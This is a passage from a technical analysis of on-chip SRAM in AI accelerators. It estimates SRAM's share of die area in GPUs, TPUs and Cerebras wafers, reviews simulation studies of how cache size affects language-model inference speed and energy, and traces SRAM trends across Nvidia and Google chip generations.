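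TPUv4i, a 7-nanometre inference chip from 2020, is a better guide to current chips. Its CMEM, a 128-megabyte block of SRAM, takes up 28 percent of a die of just under 400 square millimetres, or at most 112 square millimetres. The 28 percent figure comes from Google's own floorplan rather than from an outline on a photograph. The same capacity would need 41 square millimetres in banks as dense as those of Waqar and colleagues, so the real block is up to 2.7 times that minimum.

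Cerebras has described the cores of the WSE-2, the 7-nanometre predecessor of the WSE-3, in similar detail. Each core covers about 38,000 square micrometres, and its 48 kilobytes of memory take up half of that. The memory of all 850,000 cores covers about 35 percent of the wafer, only 1.3 times the minimum.

These chips all use 7-nanometre processes, so the area per megabyte can be compared directly:

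| What the area covers | Area per megabyte (mm²) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcells only | 0.22 | cell area in Waqar and colleagues |
| Cells and access circuits in a dense bank | 0.32 | simulation by Waqar and colleagues |
| Core memory of the WSE-2 | 0.41 | Cerebras's description |
| CMEM of TPUv4i | up to 0.88 | Google's floorplan |
| L2 cache of the A100 | 2.4 | area model |

The figures from chip designers are fairly close to the minimum. The model's figure for the A100 is nearly three times Google's figure for the same manufacturing generation.

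### Where the extra area comes from

Part of the difference is real, because a GPU's SRAM has to do more than that of a TPU or a Cerebras core. First, it needs more access circuits. Each memory bank has decoders to select a row and sense amplifiers to detect the small voltage that a cell puts on its bitline. *Heterogeneous Memory Design Exploration for AI Accelerators* (2026) compares complete banks and finds that larger ones spread this overhead over more cells, which makes them denser. But a bank can handle only a few requests at a time, and a GPU cache has to answer many cores at once, so designers divide the cache into many smaller banks. GB202's L2 appears to have 64.

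Register files need even more simultaneous access. A GPU core executes each instruction for 32 threads together, and each thread may need to read two or more numbers and write a result. In an ordinary six-transistor cell, reads and writes share the same wires. Adding two transistors creates a separate path for reading, and Waqar and colleagues calculate that this makes the cell 33 percent larger. According to *Heterogeneous Memory Design Exploration for AI Accelerators*, a full dual-port SRAM takes about twice the area of a single-port one.

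Each additional port needs its own wires across the cell in both directions, so the cell's area grows roughly with the square of the number of ports. GPU designers avoid most of this growth by dividing the register file into many small banks with few ports each. The cells stay small, but the core needs more decoders and sense amplifiers, and a switch to carry numbers from different banks to the right arithmetic unit.

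Cache tags and error correction also add bits that the published capacities omit. A tag of about four bytes for every 128-byte block of data adds 3 percent. A common error-correcting code stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, which adds 12.5 percent. Designers may also choose a faster cell, which in Intel's 18A process is about 10 percent larger than the densest one.

These three additions raise the area per megabyte from 0.32 to about 0.41 square millimetres. That matches the WSE-2's figure, though perhaps by coincidence, since a Cerebras core doesn't need cache tags. An area of 0.41 accounts for less than half of Google's 0.88 and about a sixth of the model's 2.4.

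The remainder must come from smaller banks, queues for waiting requests, the network between the cache and the cores, and error in the estimates. The network is probably large on a GPU, where every core can read every part of the L2. Still, differences in function alone can't easily explain a factor of nearly three over Google's block. Errors in scaling CACTI's results to 7 nanometres probably contribute, because moving to a smaller process shrinks cells, access circuits and wires by different amounts.

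### Which parts shrink with logic

The formula in the previous section uses the share of the die that stays the same size on a new node. This is smaller than the share occupied by memory blocks, because the row decoders, tag comparators, error-correction circuits and request queues in those blocks are ordinary logic and shrink as other logic does. Bitcells and sense amplifiers shrink little. Sense amplifiers have to distinguish small voltages, which requires closely matched transistors.

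Wiring is somewhere in between. *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs* (McLellan, 2021) reports Google's finding that wires improved much less than logic between the 45- and 7-nanometre generations, and that the energy they need per unit of length fell by less than half. Wires run above the transistors and take up little silicon, but long ones need amplifying circuits. Those circuits can shrink, but more of them are needed as wires get thinner and more resistive.

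McLellan also relays a longer-term comparison, in which a square millimetre at 7 nanometres holds about a fifth of the SRAM that ideal scaling from 65 nanometres would have allowed. Under ideal scaling, area falls with the square of the number in the node's name. That would have increased density 86-fold, so the actual increase was about 17-fold. Some of the shortfall arises because node names shrank faster than real dimensions, which affects logic too. But the comparison suggests that SRAM was shrinking more slowly than logic well before its cells stopped shrinking altogether.

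A memory block can get smaller on a new node even when its cells do not, because its control circuits still shrink. Suppose half of a GPU's memory area is arrays and half is control logic and wiring that shrinks like other logic. A GPU with 20 percent of its area in memory blocks then has the same density penalty as one with 10 percent in arrays alone. The WSE-2's memory is close to the minimum area, so it must be mostly arrays, and a new node would shrink it only a little.

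### A range for GPUs and a range for SRAM-heavy chips

A reasonable estimate is that SRAM takes up 10 to 20 percent of the die in general-purpose data-centre GPUs such as the A100, H100 and B200, counting the control circuits in the memory blocks. The lower end assumes that a GPU needs as much area per megabyte as Google's CMEM, which is 2.7 times the minimum. On that assumption, SRAM takes up 11 percent of the H100's full die. A GPU's registers and L2 cache are harder to build than CMEM, so the true figure is unlikely to be much lower.

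The upper end of the range is a judgement. The A100 model gives about 30 percent, but it depends on an area per megabyte that no chip designer's figure supports. The share could be above 20 percent if the network between the cores and the L2 counts as memory, but most of that network is logic and wiring. GB202 has nearly twice the H100's minimum share, so it probably belongs in the upper half of the range or a little above it.

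SRAM takes up roughly 25 to 40 percent of the die in chips that rely on large on-chip memories. In TPUv4i, the CMEM alone takes up 28 percent. The share is about 35 percent in the WSE-2 and was 37 percent in the first TPU. In the WSE-3 it is at least 23 percent, or 29 percent if the ratio of actual to minimum SRAM area is the same as in the WSE-2. If TPU v4's SRAM takes up 2.7 times its minimum area, its share is 23 or 24 percent, just below the range.

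The share of the die that is SRAM may differ widely between Google's two newest TPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* lists 128 megabytes of on-chip SRAM for the TPU 8t, the training chip, and 384 megabytes for the TPU 8i, the inference chip. If each has 800 square millimetres of compute silicon, SRAM would take up about 11 percent of the 8t and 33 percent of the 8i, using the same density and overhead as for the H100. Those shares would halve for a chip with two compute dies of that size.

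If analog circuits take up 20 percent of the die and nothing in the memory blocks shrinks, a GPU that is 10 to 20 percent SRAM ends up 5 to 11 percent larger after a shrink like N5 to N3E than it would if SRAM shrank as much as logic. The true penalty is probably in the lower half of that range, because part of each memory block is logic, which does shrink. With an SRAM share of 25 to 40 percent, the die ends up 13 to 21 percent larger, and a design with memory as dense as the WSE-2's would see nearly all of that increase.

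## What simulations show about more or less on-chip memory

A designer who finds SRAM too expensive can use less of it and have the chip fetch more data from HBM. Chipmakers rarely build two GPUs that differ only in the size of one cache, so researchers estimate the effect by simulating such chips. In most of these simulations, language models run only slightly faster with more SRAM than current GPUs have. The possible energy savings are larger, mainly for long prompts.

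### Traffic and the square root of capacity

The multiplication of two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices from the first section shows why the returns diminish. If the chip divides the work into tiles of t by t numbers, it uses each number it fetches in t multiply-adds. At two bytes per number, the chip then reads 4n³/t bytes of input, where n is 8,192.

The cache has to hold one t × t tile from each input and one of the result, or 3t² numbers. It usually has room for two sets, so that the next tiles can load while the cores process the current ones. At two bytes per number, that takes 12t² bytes, so a cache of C bytes allows t = √(C/12). Traffic is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of capacity, and halving it takes four times as much cache.

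The table applies this to an A100, whose HBM delivers 2 terabytes per second.

| Cache | Tile side | Read from HBM | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 296 | 7.4 GB | 3.7 ms |
| 10 MB | 935 | 2.4 GB | 1.2 ms |
| 40 MB (A100) | 1,869 | 1.2 GB | 0.6 ms |

The A100 needs 3.5 milliseconds for the arithmetic and transfers the data at the same time. In this ideal case, increasing the cache size speeds up the multiplication up to slightly more than 1 megabyte, and beyond that only saves energy.

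The square root also means that using cache to make up for limited HBM bandwidth takes a lot of chip area. If a new process lets a designer fit 1.6 times as many arithmetic units on a chip with the same HBM, the cache has to grow to 1.6², or 2.56, times its size to keep the same balance between arithmetic and transfers. For the H100's 50-megabyte L2, that means another 78 megabytes. At the previous section's lower estimate of the H100's area per megabyte, the extra cache would cover about 53 square millimetres, compared with 33 if SRAM had shrunk as much as logic, a difference of about 2.5 percent of the die. The designer may not need the extra cache, because on the A100 the arithmetic already takes six times as long as the transfers.

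The square-root rule no longer applies once the cache can hold a whole matrix. Each matrix in the example takes up 128 megabytes, so a 160-megabyte cache could hold one while the chip streams in the other, reading each input only once. Traffic would fall to 0.27 gigabytes, less than half of what the rule predicts.

### Changing the caches of a simulated A100

Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference*, tested how much the amount of on-chip memory matters for a language model. Their simulator, LLMCompass, divides each operation into tiles that fit in the L2 cache, then divides those into smaller tiles that fit in each core's memory. It tries many tile sizes and schedules and keeps the fastest combination. Its average error against real hardware was 0.7 percent for prefill and 7.5 percent for decode. The 30 percent estimate of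 the A100's SRAM share in the previous section also comes from LLMCompass's area model.

The workload was one layer of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, split across four A100s processing eight prompts of 2,048 tokens each. The last column of the table divides the change in speed by the change in modelled die area.

| Memory enlarged | Capacity | Prefill speed | Prefill speed per unit of die area |
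|---|---|---|---|
| Shared memory and L1, per core | 64 to 192 KB | +18.0% | +12% |
| Shared memory and L1, per core | 192 to 1,024 KB | +0.2% | −22% |
| L2 cache | 10 to 40 MB | +11.8% | +2% |
| L2 cache | 40 to 80 MB | +0.01% | −10% |

The gains stop at the A100's actual capacities of 192 kilobytes per core and 40 megabytes of L2. The area model probably overstates SRAM's area, so larger memories may be somewhat better value than the last column suggests. But a gain of 0.01 percent wouldn't justify much extra area on any estimate.

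Tiles of 128 by 128 need exactly 192 kilobytes under the formula above. Zhang and colleagues found that tiles of this size are just large enough to keep a core's multiply-add grids fully busy, so larger ones add almost nothing. The L2 finding may have a similar explanation. With square tiles, a 10-megabyte cache holds a piece of the result that divides into only about 50 core-sized tiles, too few for the A100's 108 cores, while a 40-megabyte cache holds about 200.

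In the simulations, more on-chip memory hardly sped up decode. The gain was 0.5 percent from raising the memory per core from 64 to 1,024 kilobytes, and 0.7 percent from raising the L2 cache from 10 to 80 megabytes. Larger tiles don't help because the chip already reads each weight only once per token, and GPT-3's 350 gigabytes of weights are far too large to stay in a cache between tokens.

A very small model's weights can fit in on-chip memory. Lee and colleagues simulated a chip for robots and other devices running Llama 3.2 1B, whose weights take up 486 megabytes at four bits each. Raising the chip's cache from 8 to 256 megabytes cut the energy for decode by up to 30 percent. With a gigabyte of cache, the whole model stayed on the chip, and decode took 75 to 80 percent less energy. Cache helps decode most when it can hold all of the weights, but a large model's weights are far too big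 for the cache on one GPU.

### Removing half of the chip

Zhang and colleagues also simulated the A100's full die with half the cores and half the L2 cache but the same HBM. The die was 42 percent smaller and kept 95.3 percent of the original speed on average. It kept 99 percent with short prompts and long answers, but only 80 percent with 2,048-token prompts and 256-token answers, because prefill took up more of the time.

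This result combines changes to arithmetic and SRAM, so it doesn't show how much the smaller cache alone reduced speed. By the paper's estimates, the cost of the die fell from $151 to $80, but the HBM still cost $560, so performance per dollar improved by only 6 percent.

The same research group later modelled an H100 running BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *SPAD*, found that about 30 megabytes of L2 is enough for inference, compared with the H100's 50. They then designed separate chips for prefill and decode:

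| | H100 | Prefill Chip | Decode Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 990 | 1,920 | 540 |
| L1 and L2 cache | 84 MB | 73 MB | 48 MB |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 2.05 | 3.35 |
| Estimated die area (mm²) | 814 | 784 | 520 |
| Prefill speed | 1 | 1.08 | 0.69 |
| Decode speed | 1 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Estimated cost of die and memory | 1 | 0.48 | 0.88 |

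The Decode Chip has 43 percent less cache than the H100 and decodes 3 percent more slowly. It also has less arithmetic capacity, so the smaller caches can account for only part of the slowdown.

The Prefill Chip can do nearly twice as much matrix arithmetic as the H100 and has 13 percent less cache, which is the kind of design that flat SRAM density encourages. It is only 8 percent faster, partly because it uses GDDR7, which is cheaper than HBM but has less bandwidth. Lower bandwidth slows steps such as softmax, which turns scores into weights that sum to one, because they do little arithmetic per number. GDDR7 also accounts for most of the 52 percent cost saving. In both designs, the choice of external memory affects cost much more than the amount of SRAM does.

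### Much larger caches

*Exploring the Efficiency of 3D-Stacked AI Chip Architecture for LLM Inference* (2026) simulates a chip with DRAM stacked on its cores. Doubling the SRAM in each core made prefill 3.5 percent faster on average, and multiplying it by 32 made prefill only 16.3 percent faster. With half a megabyte per core, the chip already achieved 67 percent of its peak arithmetic speed, which limited the possible gain.

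Decode benefited from more SRAM on this chip, up to 8 megabytes per core, because the chip needs room for data it has requested in advance. If a memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second and takes a microsecond to respond, the chip needs room for the 3.35 megabytes that are on their way at any moment. The L2 cache of a current GPU has enough room for that, but a chip with faster stacked memory needs more. Once there is enough SRAM to use the full bandwidth, adding more has no effect.

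Nvidia's researchers reported larger gains in 2021 in *GPU Domain Specialization via Composable On-Package Architecture*. They simulated COPA-GPU, a GPU made from several dies in one package, which would let Nvidia add cache and memory bandwidth for deep learning without changing the compute die. With 16 times as much cache and 1.6 times the DRAM bandwidth, each GPU was 31 percent faster in training and 35 percent faster in inference. Large training jobs needed half as many GPUs.

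These gains combine the effects of cache and bandwidth. Even if the cache were responsible for all of them, each doubling would have added only 7 to 8 percent. That is still much more than the 0.01 percent LLMCompass found for the step from 40 to 80 megabytes. The extra bandwidth probably explains part of the difference. The workloads may also contribute, since the study covered training and the neural networks of 2021.

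Waqar and colleagues simulated a smaller GPU, Nvidia's RTX 3070, on a more varied set of 15 programs from fields such as image processing, linear algebra and deep learning. The RTX 3070 is a gaming GPU with 4 megabytes of L2. They replaced the SRAM in its L2 with a kind of DRAM that uses oxide transistors, which a factory can build in the wiring layers above the logic. Eight layers of this memory hold 32 megabytes in about the same area as the original 4.

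The larger cache raised the number of instructions per clock cycle by 8 percent on average and by up to 38 percent. Some of this gain came from the arrangement of the memory rather than its size. The best version divided the 32 megabytes into 128 banks instead of 16, so the cache could handle more requests at once. For a program that trains an image-recognition network, the cache miss rate fell by about 40 percent but speed rose by only 2 percent, because the program was limited by arithmetic.

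Waqar and colleagues also report 2.7 times the performance per watt on average. For the whole GPU to reach that figure with an 8 percent gain in speed, its power would have to fall by 60 percent, so the figure probably covers only the L2 cache.

Registers may be a better place for denser memory. In the simulated programs, the GPU overwrote or discarded more than 99 percent of register values within 100,000 clock cycles, about a tenth of a millisecond. Registers can therefore use cells that slowly lose their charge. A register bank made from two layers of oxide cells had three read ports and took up 76 percent of the area of an SRAM bank with one read port.

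Using that space for more threads or cores made some arithmetic-heavy programs about 10 percent faster. However, writing to the oxide cells takes more energy, so in about 40 percent of the densest designs, the register file would use more power than one made of SRAM.

### Energy per bit

A cache that doesn't make a chip faster can still save energy by reducing reads from HBM. Lee and colleagues estimated the savings with their simulator, LLMET. The large caches they simulated use gain cells, which store each bit with two oxide transistors in layers above the logic. The table gives the energy per bit in picojoules (1 picojoule is 1,000 femtojoules).

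| Memory | A100-like chip (7 nm) | B200-like chip (3 nm) |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache of current size, SRAM | 0.50 (40 MB) | 0.92 (128 MB) |
| 1 GB of SRAM | 2.78 | 2.42 |
| 1 GB of gain cells | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| 4 GB of gain cells | not given | 0.98 |
| HBM | 6.6 | 5.74 |

HBM uses 13 times as much energy per bit as the A100's L2 cache. The ratio of 400 in the first section is higher because it compared HBM with moving a bit over on-chip wiring, while the figures here include reading the memory itself.

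A gigabyte of ordinary SRAM would lose most of this advantage. Its banks would spread over hundreds of square millimetres or more, and the branching wires that connect them, called an H-tree, would span that whole area. Each read would use more than five times as much energy as a read from the A100's present cache. Lee and colleagues consider flat SRAM impractical at this size because of its area and wiring. Gain cells in stacked layers need shorter wires, and a gigabyte of them makes the chip at most 23 percent larger.

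The extra energy applies to every L2 read, including those that a 40-megabyte cache could have served. Suppose the larger cache removes 95 percent of HBM reads, the largest reduction Lee and colleagues found. With the 7-nanometre figures, a gigabyte of SRAM then saves energy only if the chip reads fewer than about 2.7 bits from L2 for every bit it used to read from HBM. With gain cells, the limit is about 11 bits. In the simulation of small devices, larger caches sometimes increased the energy needed for short prompts because each cache read used more energy.

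For servers, Lee and colleagues simulated prefill on two A100s running Llama 3.1 70B. With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, raising L2 from 40 megabytes to 1 gigabyte cut chip energy by 44 percent. On eight B200-like GPUs running Llama 3.1 405B, raising L2 from 128 megabytes to 4 gigabytes cut chip energy by up to 24 percent, reached at 32,000 tokens.

Under the square-root rule, increasing the cache from 40 megabytes to a gigabyte would reduce HBM traffic by about 80 percent. LLMET finds a reduction of up to 95 percent because it assumes software that adapts to a larger cache. The software keeps a whole matrix on the chip when it fits. It also combines the steps of attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with each other, so that intermediate results never go to HBM.

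The savings level off as prompts get longer, because the reusable data no longer fit in the cache. They level off sooner with larger batches. The chip handles attention separately for each prompt, and for prompts of 2,000 tokens a cache of 40 to 128 megabytes already allows most of the possible reuse. Arithmetic also uses a larger share of the energy in a large batch, so reducing memory traffic saves a smaller share. For the 405-billion-parameter model, 256 to 512 megabytes is enough for prompts under 16,000 tokens.

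Even the largest energy saving is worth little compared with the price of the hardware. An A100 running at its 400-watt limit for four years uses about 14,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $1,100 at an illustrative 8 cents each. Saving 44 percent of that would be worth about $500. Zhang and colleagues put the price of an eight-GPU A100 server at over $100,000, or over $12,500 per GPU, so the saving is at most 4 percent of the purchase price. The saving would be worth more where a shortage of power limits how many chips an operator can run.

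In *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks*, Atmer, Yao and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about energy. They simulated a chip with 16 to 1,024 kilobytes of SRAM beside each core's arithmetic units and found that it used the least energy with 32 kilobytes. SRAM leaks current even when idle, and above 32 to 64 kilobytes the extra leakage outweighed the time saved.

But their energy totals leave out external memory, where a larger buffer saves the most energy. They also modelled a 45-nanometre process, several generations older than those of current AI chips. Their result shows that idle SRAM uses energy, but it doesn't establish how much SRAM a current GPU should have. LLMET includes HBM, but Lee and colleagues checked only its area estimates against a real chip, so its estimates of energy savings are less certain than LLMCompass's results for speed.

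### Software, prices and heat

The best size for a cache depends on software, which can change after a chip is built. When several chips share a model, they regularly exchange partial results, and their HBM is mostly idle during these exchanges. *PRESERVE* (2025) proposes using that time to load the next weights and parts of the KV cache into L2. With this prefetching, throughput per unit of chip area in its model of an AI accelerator keeps rising until L2 reaches 104 megabytes, far above the 30 to 40 megabytes at which the LLMCompass simulations levelled off.

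Software can also reduce the need for SRAM. If a model uses one-byte numbers instead of two-byte ones, each number takes half as much traffic, and the cache can hold tiles with twice as many numbers. Together, these cut traffic by a factor of 2.8, as much as a cache eight times the size would. Chips usually do one-byte arithmetic twice as fast, so traffic per second of arithmetic falls by a factor of only 1.4, as it would if the cache doubled in size. In practice the gain is somewhat smaller, because chips keep the running totals in a larger format.

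Prices can change a result even more. In their 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues also replaced the A100's 80 gigabytes of HBM with 512 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, which has half the bandwidth. The larger memory fits batches more than 12 times as big, so each read of the weights serves many more users. They also halved the number of cores, enlarged the multiply-add grids and quadrupled the local memory per core. Throughput rose by a factor of 1.42 and performance per dollar by a factor of 3.41, but each request took 9.2 times as long on average.

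The 3.41 figure for the gain per dollar, unlike the throughput gain, depends on memory prices. It assumes that HBM costs $7 per gigabyte and ordinary DRAM only 30 cents. If DRAM cost more than about $1.70 a gigabyte and HBM stayed at $7, the design would be worse value than the original A100. In 2025, the same group assumed $3 per gigabyte for GDDR7. At that price, 512 gigabytes would cost over $1,500, more than twice the 2023 estimate for the entire A100 and its memory.

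Heat could make large caches either more or less attractive than the simulations suggest, because LLMCompass assumes a fixed clock speed, whereas a real GPU slows down when it reaches its power limit. A cache that saves energy on HBM traffic could let a power-limited GPU run faster, even where the simulator finds no speedup.

Stacking memory above the logic makes heat harder to remove. Lee and colleagues note that this severely limits how many separate SRAM dies a chipmaker can stack. They expect gain cells to be easier to cool, because the layers are only a few micrometres thick, but they simulated energy, traffic and area, not temperature. If the chip has to run more slowly to stay cool, the larger cache could make it slower overall.

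## How GPU and TPU designers have changed their on-chip memory

In the LLMCompass simulations, giving an A100 more than its actual 87 megabytes of SRAM had almost no benefit. Yet Nvidia's B200, introduced four years later, has 237 megabytes, and Google's 2026 inference chip has three times as much SRAM as its predecessor. Both companies know their workloads far better than outside researchers do, so their chips are also evidence of how much SRAM is worth the chip area it takes up.

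Product histories can't isolate the effect of flat SRAM density. From one chip to the next, designers usually changed the process node, the amount of silicon and the number format together, while the main workload moved from image recognition to language models. Any of these changes could explain why a chip has more or less on-chip memory than its predecessor. Comparisons between chips that differ in only a few respects are the most informative.

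### Nvidia's GPUs from P100 to Rubin

The table covers Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs since 2016. Throughput is in petaFLOPS (thousands of trillions of operations per second) for two-byte numbers. It excludes the higher rates Nvidia quotes for matrices in which half the numbers are zero. For the B200, the figure is half the one-byte rate Nvidia lists for the Blackwell generation.

| GPU | Year | Process | Die area (mm²) | Registers (MB) | L1, shared and tensor memory (MB) | L2 (MB) | Throughput (petaFLOPS) | SRAM per petaFLOPS (MB) |
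|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 610 | 14 | 5 | 4 | 0.0212 | 1,080 |
| V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 815 | 20 | 10 | 6 | 0.125 | 290 |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 826 | 27 | 20 | 40 | 0.312 | 280 |
| H100 | 2022 | 4N (N5 family) | 814 | 33 | 33 | 50 | 0.99 | 117 |
| B200 | 2024 | 4NP (N5 family) | about 1,600 (two dies) | 37 | 74 | 126 | 2.5 | 95 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 3 nm | about 1,600 (two dies) | not disclosed | at least 135 | not disclosed | 4 | not disclosed |

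From the P100 to the B200, total SRAM grew about tenfold and throughput nearly 120-fold, so SRAM per unit of throughput fell by a factor of 11. Most of that fall came with the V100, which introduced matrix units (Nvidia calls them Tensor Cores) and had six times the throughput of the P100 with only 1.6 times the SRAM. The P100 fetched its inputs from registers for each multiply-add, whereas a matrix unit fetches two small matrices and uses each number several times.

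Later generations extended this reuse by having more threads work on one multiplication. According to Nvidia, the group grew from 8 threads in the V100 to a full set of 32 in the A100 and 128 in the H100. In the B200, two neighbouring cores can work on one multiplication and share inputs. Each core computes one of two adjacent tiles of the result, which need different strips of one input matrix but the same strip of the other. By sharing that strip, the cores store three strips between them instead of four, which saves a quarter of the SRAM for inputs.

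Nvidia has not enlarged each core's register file since the P100. Nvidia's *Ampere Tuning Guide*, its *Hopper Tuning Guide* and *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture* all list 65,536 four-byte registers per core, or 256 kilobytes. When Blackwell's faster matrix units needed more room for running totals, Nvidia added a separate tensor memory rather than more registers. Fewer circuits need access to tensor memory than to the registers, so it is probably easier to pack densely.

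### SRAM per square millimetre

SRAM per operation fell steeply, but the share of the die that Nvidia gives to memory cells barely changed. The next table multiplies each chip's SRAM capacity by the area of TSMC's densest bitcell on the same process. It assumes that the 12-nanometre process has the same cell as the 16-nanometre process, of which it is a variant. The shares are far below the estimate of 10 to 20 percent for data-centre GPUs because they include only the cells.

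| GPU | Total SRAM (MB) | SRAM per mm² of die (KB) | Bitcell area (µm²) | Bitcells' share of the die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 23 | 38 | 0.070 | 2.2% |
| V100 | 36 | 45 | 0.070 | 2.6% |
| A100 | 87 | 108 | 0.026 | 2.3% |
| H100 | 116 | 146 | 0.021 | 2.5% |
| B200 | 237 | 152 | 0.021 | 2.6% |

For eight years, Nvidia's SRAM capacity per square millimetre followed bitcell density. The largest increase in L2 cache, from 6 to 40 megabytes, came with the A100, when the bitcell became 2.7 times denser.

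From the V100 to the A100, Nvidia increased the L2 by far more than it needed to make up for limited HBM bandwidth. Throughput rose by a factor of 2.5 and bandwidth by a factor of 2.2, so under the square-root rule from the previous section, about 1.3 times as much L2 would have been enough. Nvidia provided nearly seven times as much. From the A100 to the B200, the L2 grew by a factor of 3.2, compared with 4 under the rule. Nvidia may have added cache when cache became cheap, though the A100 also had to serve larger neural networks than the V100.

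Waqar and colleagues find that on-chip memory in Nvidia's GPUs grew by more than two orders of magnitude from the Fermi generation of 2010 to Blackwell, while bitcell density rose by only one order of magnitude. They attribute the growth to the needs of GPU architecture rather than to denser SRAM.

Nvidia's published capacities support a weaker version of this. The full Fermi chip had 3.75 megabytes of registers, L1, shared memory and L2, so the B200's total is 63 times as large. Only the L2 grew more than a hundredfold, from 0.75 to 126 megabytes. The 63-fold increase is the product of three factors:

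- Bitcells became 11.5 times denser, from 0.242 to 0.021 square micrometres.
- The silicon area tripled, from 529 to about 1,600 square millimetres.
- The cells' share of that area rose 1.8 times.

Density was thus the largest factor, and it is the one that has stopped growing. From the H100 to the B200, capacity per square millimetre rose by only 4 percent, and total SRAM doubled because Nvidia put two dies in the package. However, comparing these chips doesn't show how flat SRAM density affects a design, because both use variants of N5 and their logic hardly shrank either.

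### Rubin, the first test after N5

Rubin is a better test because it is Nvidia's first data-centre GPU on a 3-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Its logic can therefore be much denser than the B200's, but its SRAM can't. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each of Rubin's two dies at around 800 square millimetres, about the same as the B200's. Nvidia gives Rubin 224 working cores, compared with 148 in the B200.

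Nvidia also gave each core more SRAM. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, report that a program can use up to 328 kilobytes of shared memory per core, compared with 228 before. Tensor memory grew from 256 to 288 kilobytes, or from 512 to 576 columns. The extra columns hold the scale factors for very small number formats, which programmers previously had to fit in among the running totals. If each core's register file is still 256 kilobytes, Rubin's cores contain 191 megabytes of SRAM in total, compared with 111 in the B200.

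Nvidia has not published the size of Rubin's L2. If it is at least as large as the B200's, Rubin has at least 317 megabytes of SRAM in total, and bitcells cover about 3.5 percent of its silicon, up from 2.6 percent. That would be the highest share in the series, and the formula for chip density predicts this kind of increase when logic shrinks and SRAM doesn't.

Moving other circuits off the compute dies may have made room for more on-chip memory. HWCooling infers from photographs that the links to other chips sit on separate small dies, probably made on an older process. Like SRAM, these interface circuits gain little from a newer process.

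Rubin has more SRAM than the B200 but much less per operation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists 17.5 petaFLOPS on eight-bit numbers and 35 on four-bit numbers, each 3.5 times the B200's rate. HWCooling gives only 25 for four-bit numbers, half the rate with zeros skipped. Ibarra and colleagues found that matrix throughput doubled on both formats, and Rubin also has 50% more cores, so the higher figure fits better.

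To keep the B200's ratio of SRAM to one-byte throughput, Rubin would need about 830 megabytes of SRAM. If each megabyte took 2.7 times the minimum area, as in Google's CMEM, SRAM would cover 35 percent of the dies, compared with 10 percent in the B200. If SRAM had become 1.6 times denser along with logic, it would still have covered 22 percent of them. Nvidia would probably have let the ratio fall even then, so flat SRAM density explains only part of the decline.

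Some of Rubin's new features use its SRAM more efficiently. Ibarra and colleagues describe a mode in which the chip stores each weight as a three-bit index into a table of eight values. Each table serves 512 weights, so the total is 3.125 bits per weight, including the table. The matrix unit looks up each value as it multiplies, so the program never has to store a decompressed copy.

Nvidia also describes a way to compress attention scores by keeping two of every four. This reduces storage and arithmetic, but Ibarra and colleagues point out that Nvidia has published no data on how it affects accuracy.

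### Google's lesson and its TPUs

McLellan summarises a 2021 Google paper on ten lessons from designing TPUs. The first lesson is that logic, wires, SRAM and DRAM improve at different rates. SRAM density, for example, was a fifth of what ideal scaling would have given.

Energy use also improved unevenly. From 45 to 7 nanometres, the energy per operation fell by a factor of 2.6 on average. The energy needed to read SRAM fell by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.4, while the energy needed to read DRAM fell by a factor of 6.3 because HBM placed the DRAM close to the processor. SRAM's energy advantage over DRAM therefore shrank by a factor of 2.6 to 4.8.

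Google described logic as relatively "free." The first TPU had one large core. Because wires are slow, Google gave TPU v2 and v3 two smaller cores each, so that signals had less far to travel.

Another lesson is that the memory and computing needs of the neural networks Google ran grew about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, they would grow 7.6-fold in the five years between N5 and N2, while the macro density of TSMC's SRAM rose 1.1-fold. McLellan had seen growth estimates of up to 40-fold a year for some models. To keep whole models on the chip, designers would have had to give SRAM more and more silicon.

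For several years, Google went the other way:

| TPU | Year | On-chip SRAM (MB) | Peak throughput (petaFLOPS) | SRAM per petaFLOPS (MB) | Same ratio for one-byte numbers (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 2020 | 160 | 0.275 (one or two bytes) | 580 | 580 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 128 (implied) | 4.6 (one byte) | 28 | 28 |
| TPU 8t | 2026 | 128 | 12.6 (four bits) | 10 | 20 |
| TPU 8i | 2026 | 384 | 10.1 (four bits) | 38 | 76 |

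The throughput figure for Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, comes from *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025), which describes the chip as the first TPU with two compute dies but doesn't give its SRAM capacity. The 128 megabytes follows from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), which says the 8i has three times as much SRAM as the previous generation. The last column assumes that the 2026 chips do one-byte arithmetic at half the speed of four-bit arithmetic, as the same paper indicates for the 8t.

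From TPU v4 to Ironwood, SRAM fell by a fifth while one-byte throughput rose 17-fold. The 8t, which Google designed mainly for training, has the same SRAM capacity as Ironwood but 37 percent more one-byte throughput. Gupta and Mugazambi note that four-bit numbers let larger model layers fit in the chip's local memory, so a smaller format partly substitutes for more SRAM.

The 8i, which Google designed for inference, has three times the SRAM of the 8t and 20 percent less throughput, so it has 3.7 times as much SRAM per unit of throughput. The two chips offer the most useful comparison from either company, because Google designed both at the same time and they differ mainly in their intended workload. By the earlier estimate, SRAM also takes up about three times as large a share of the 8i's die as of the 8t's.

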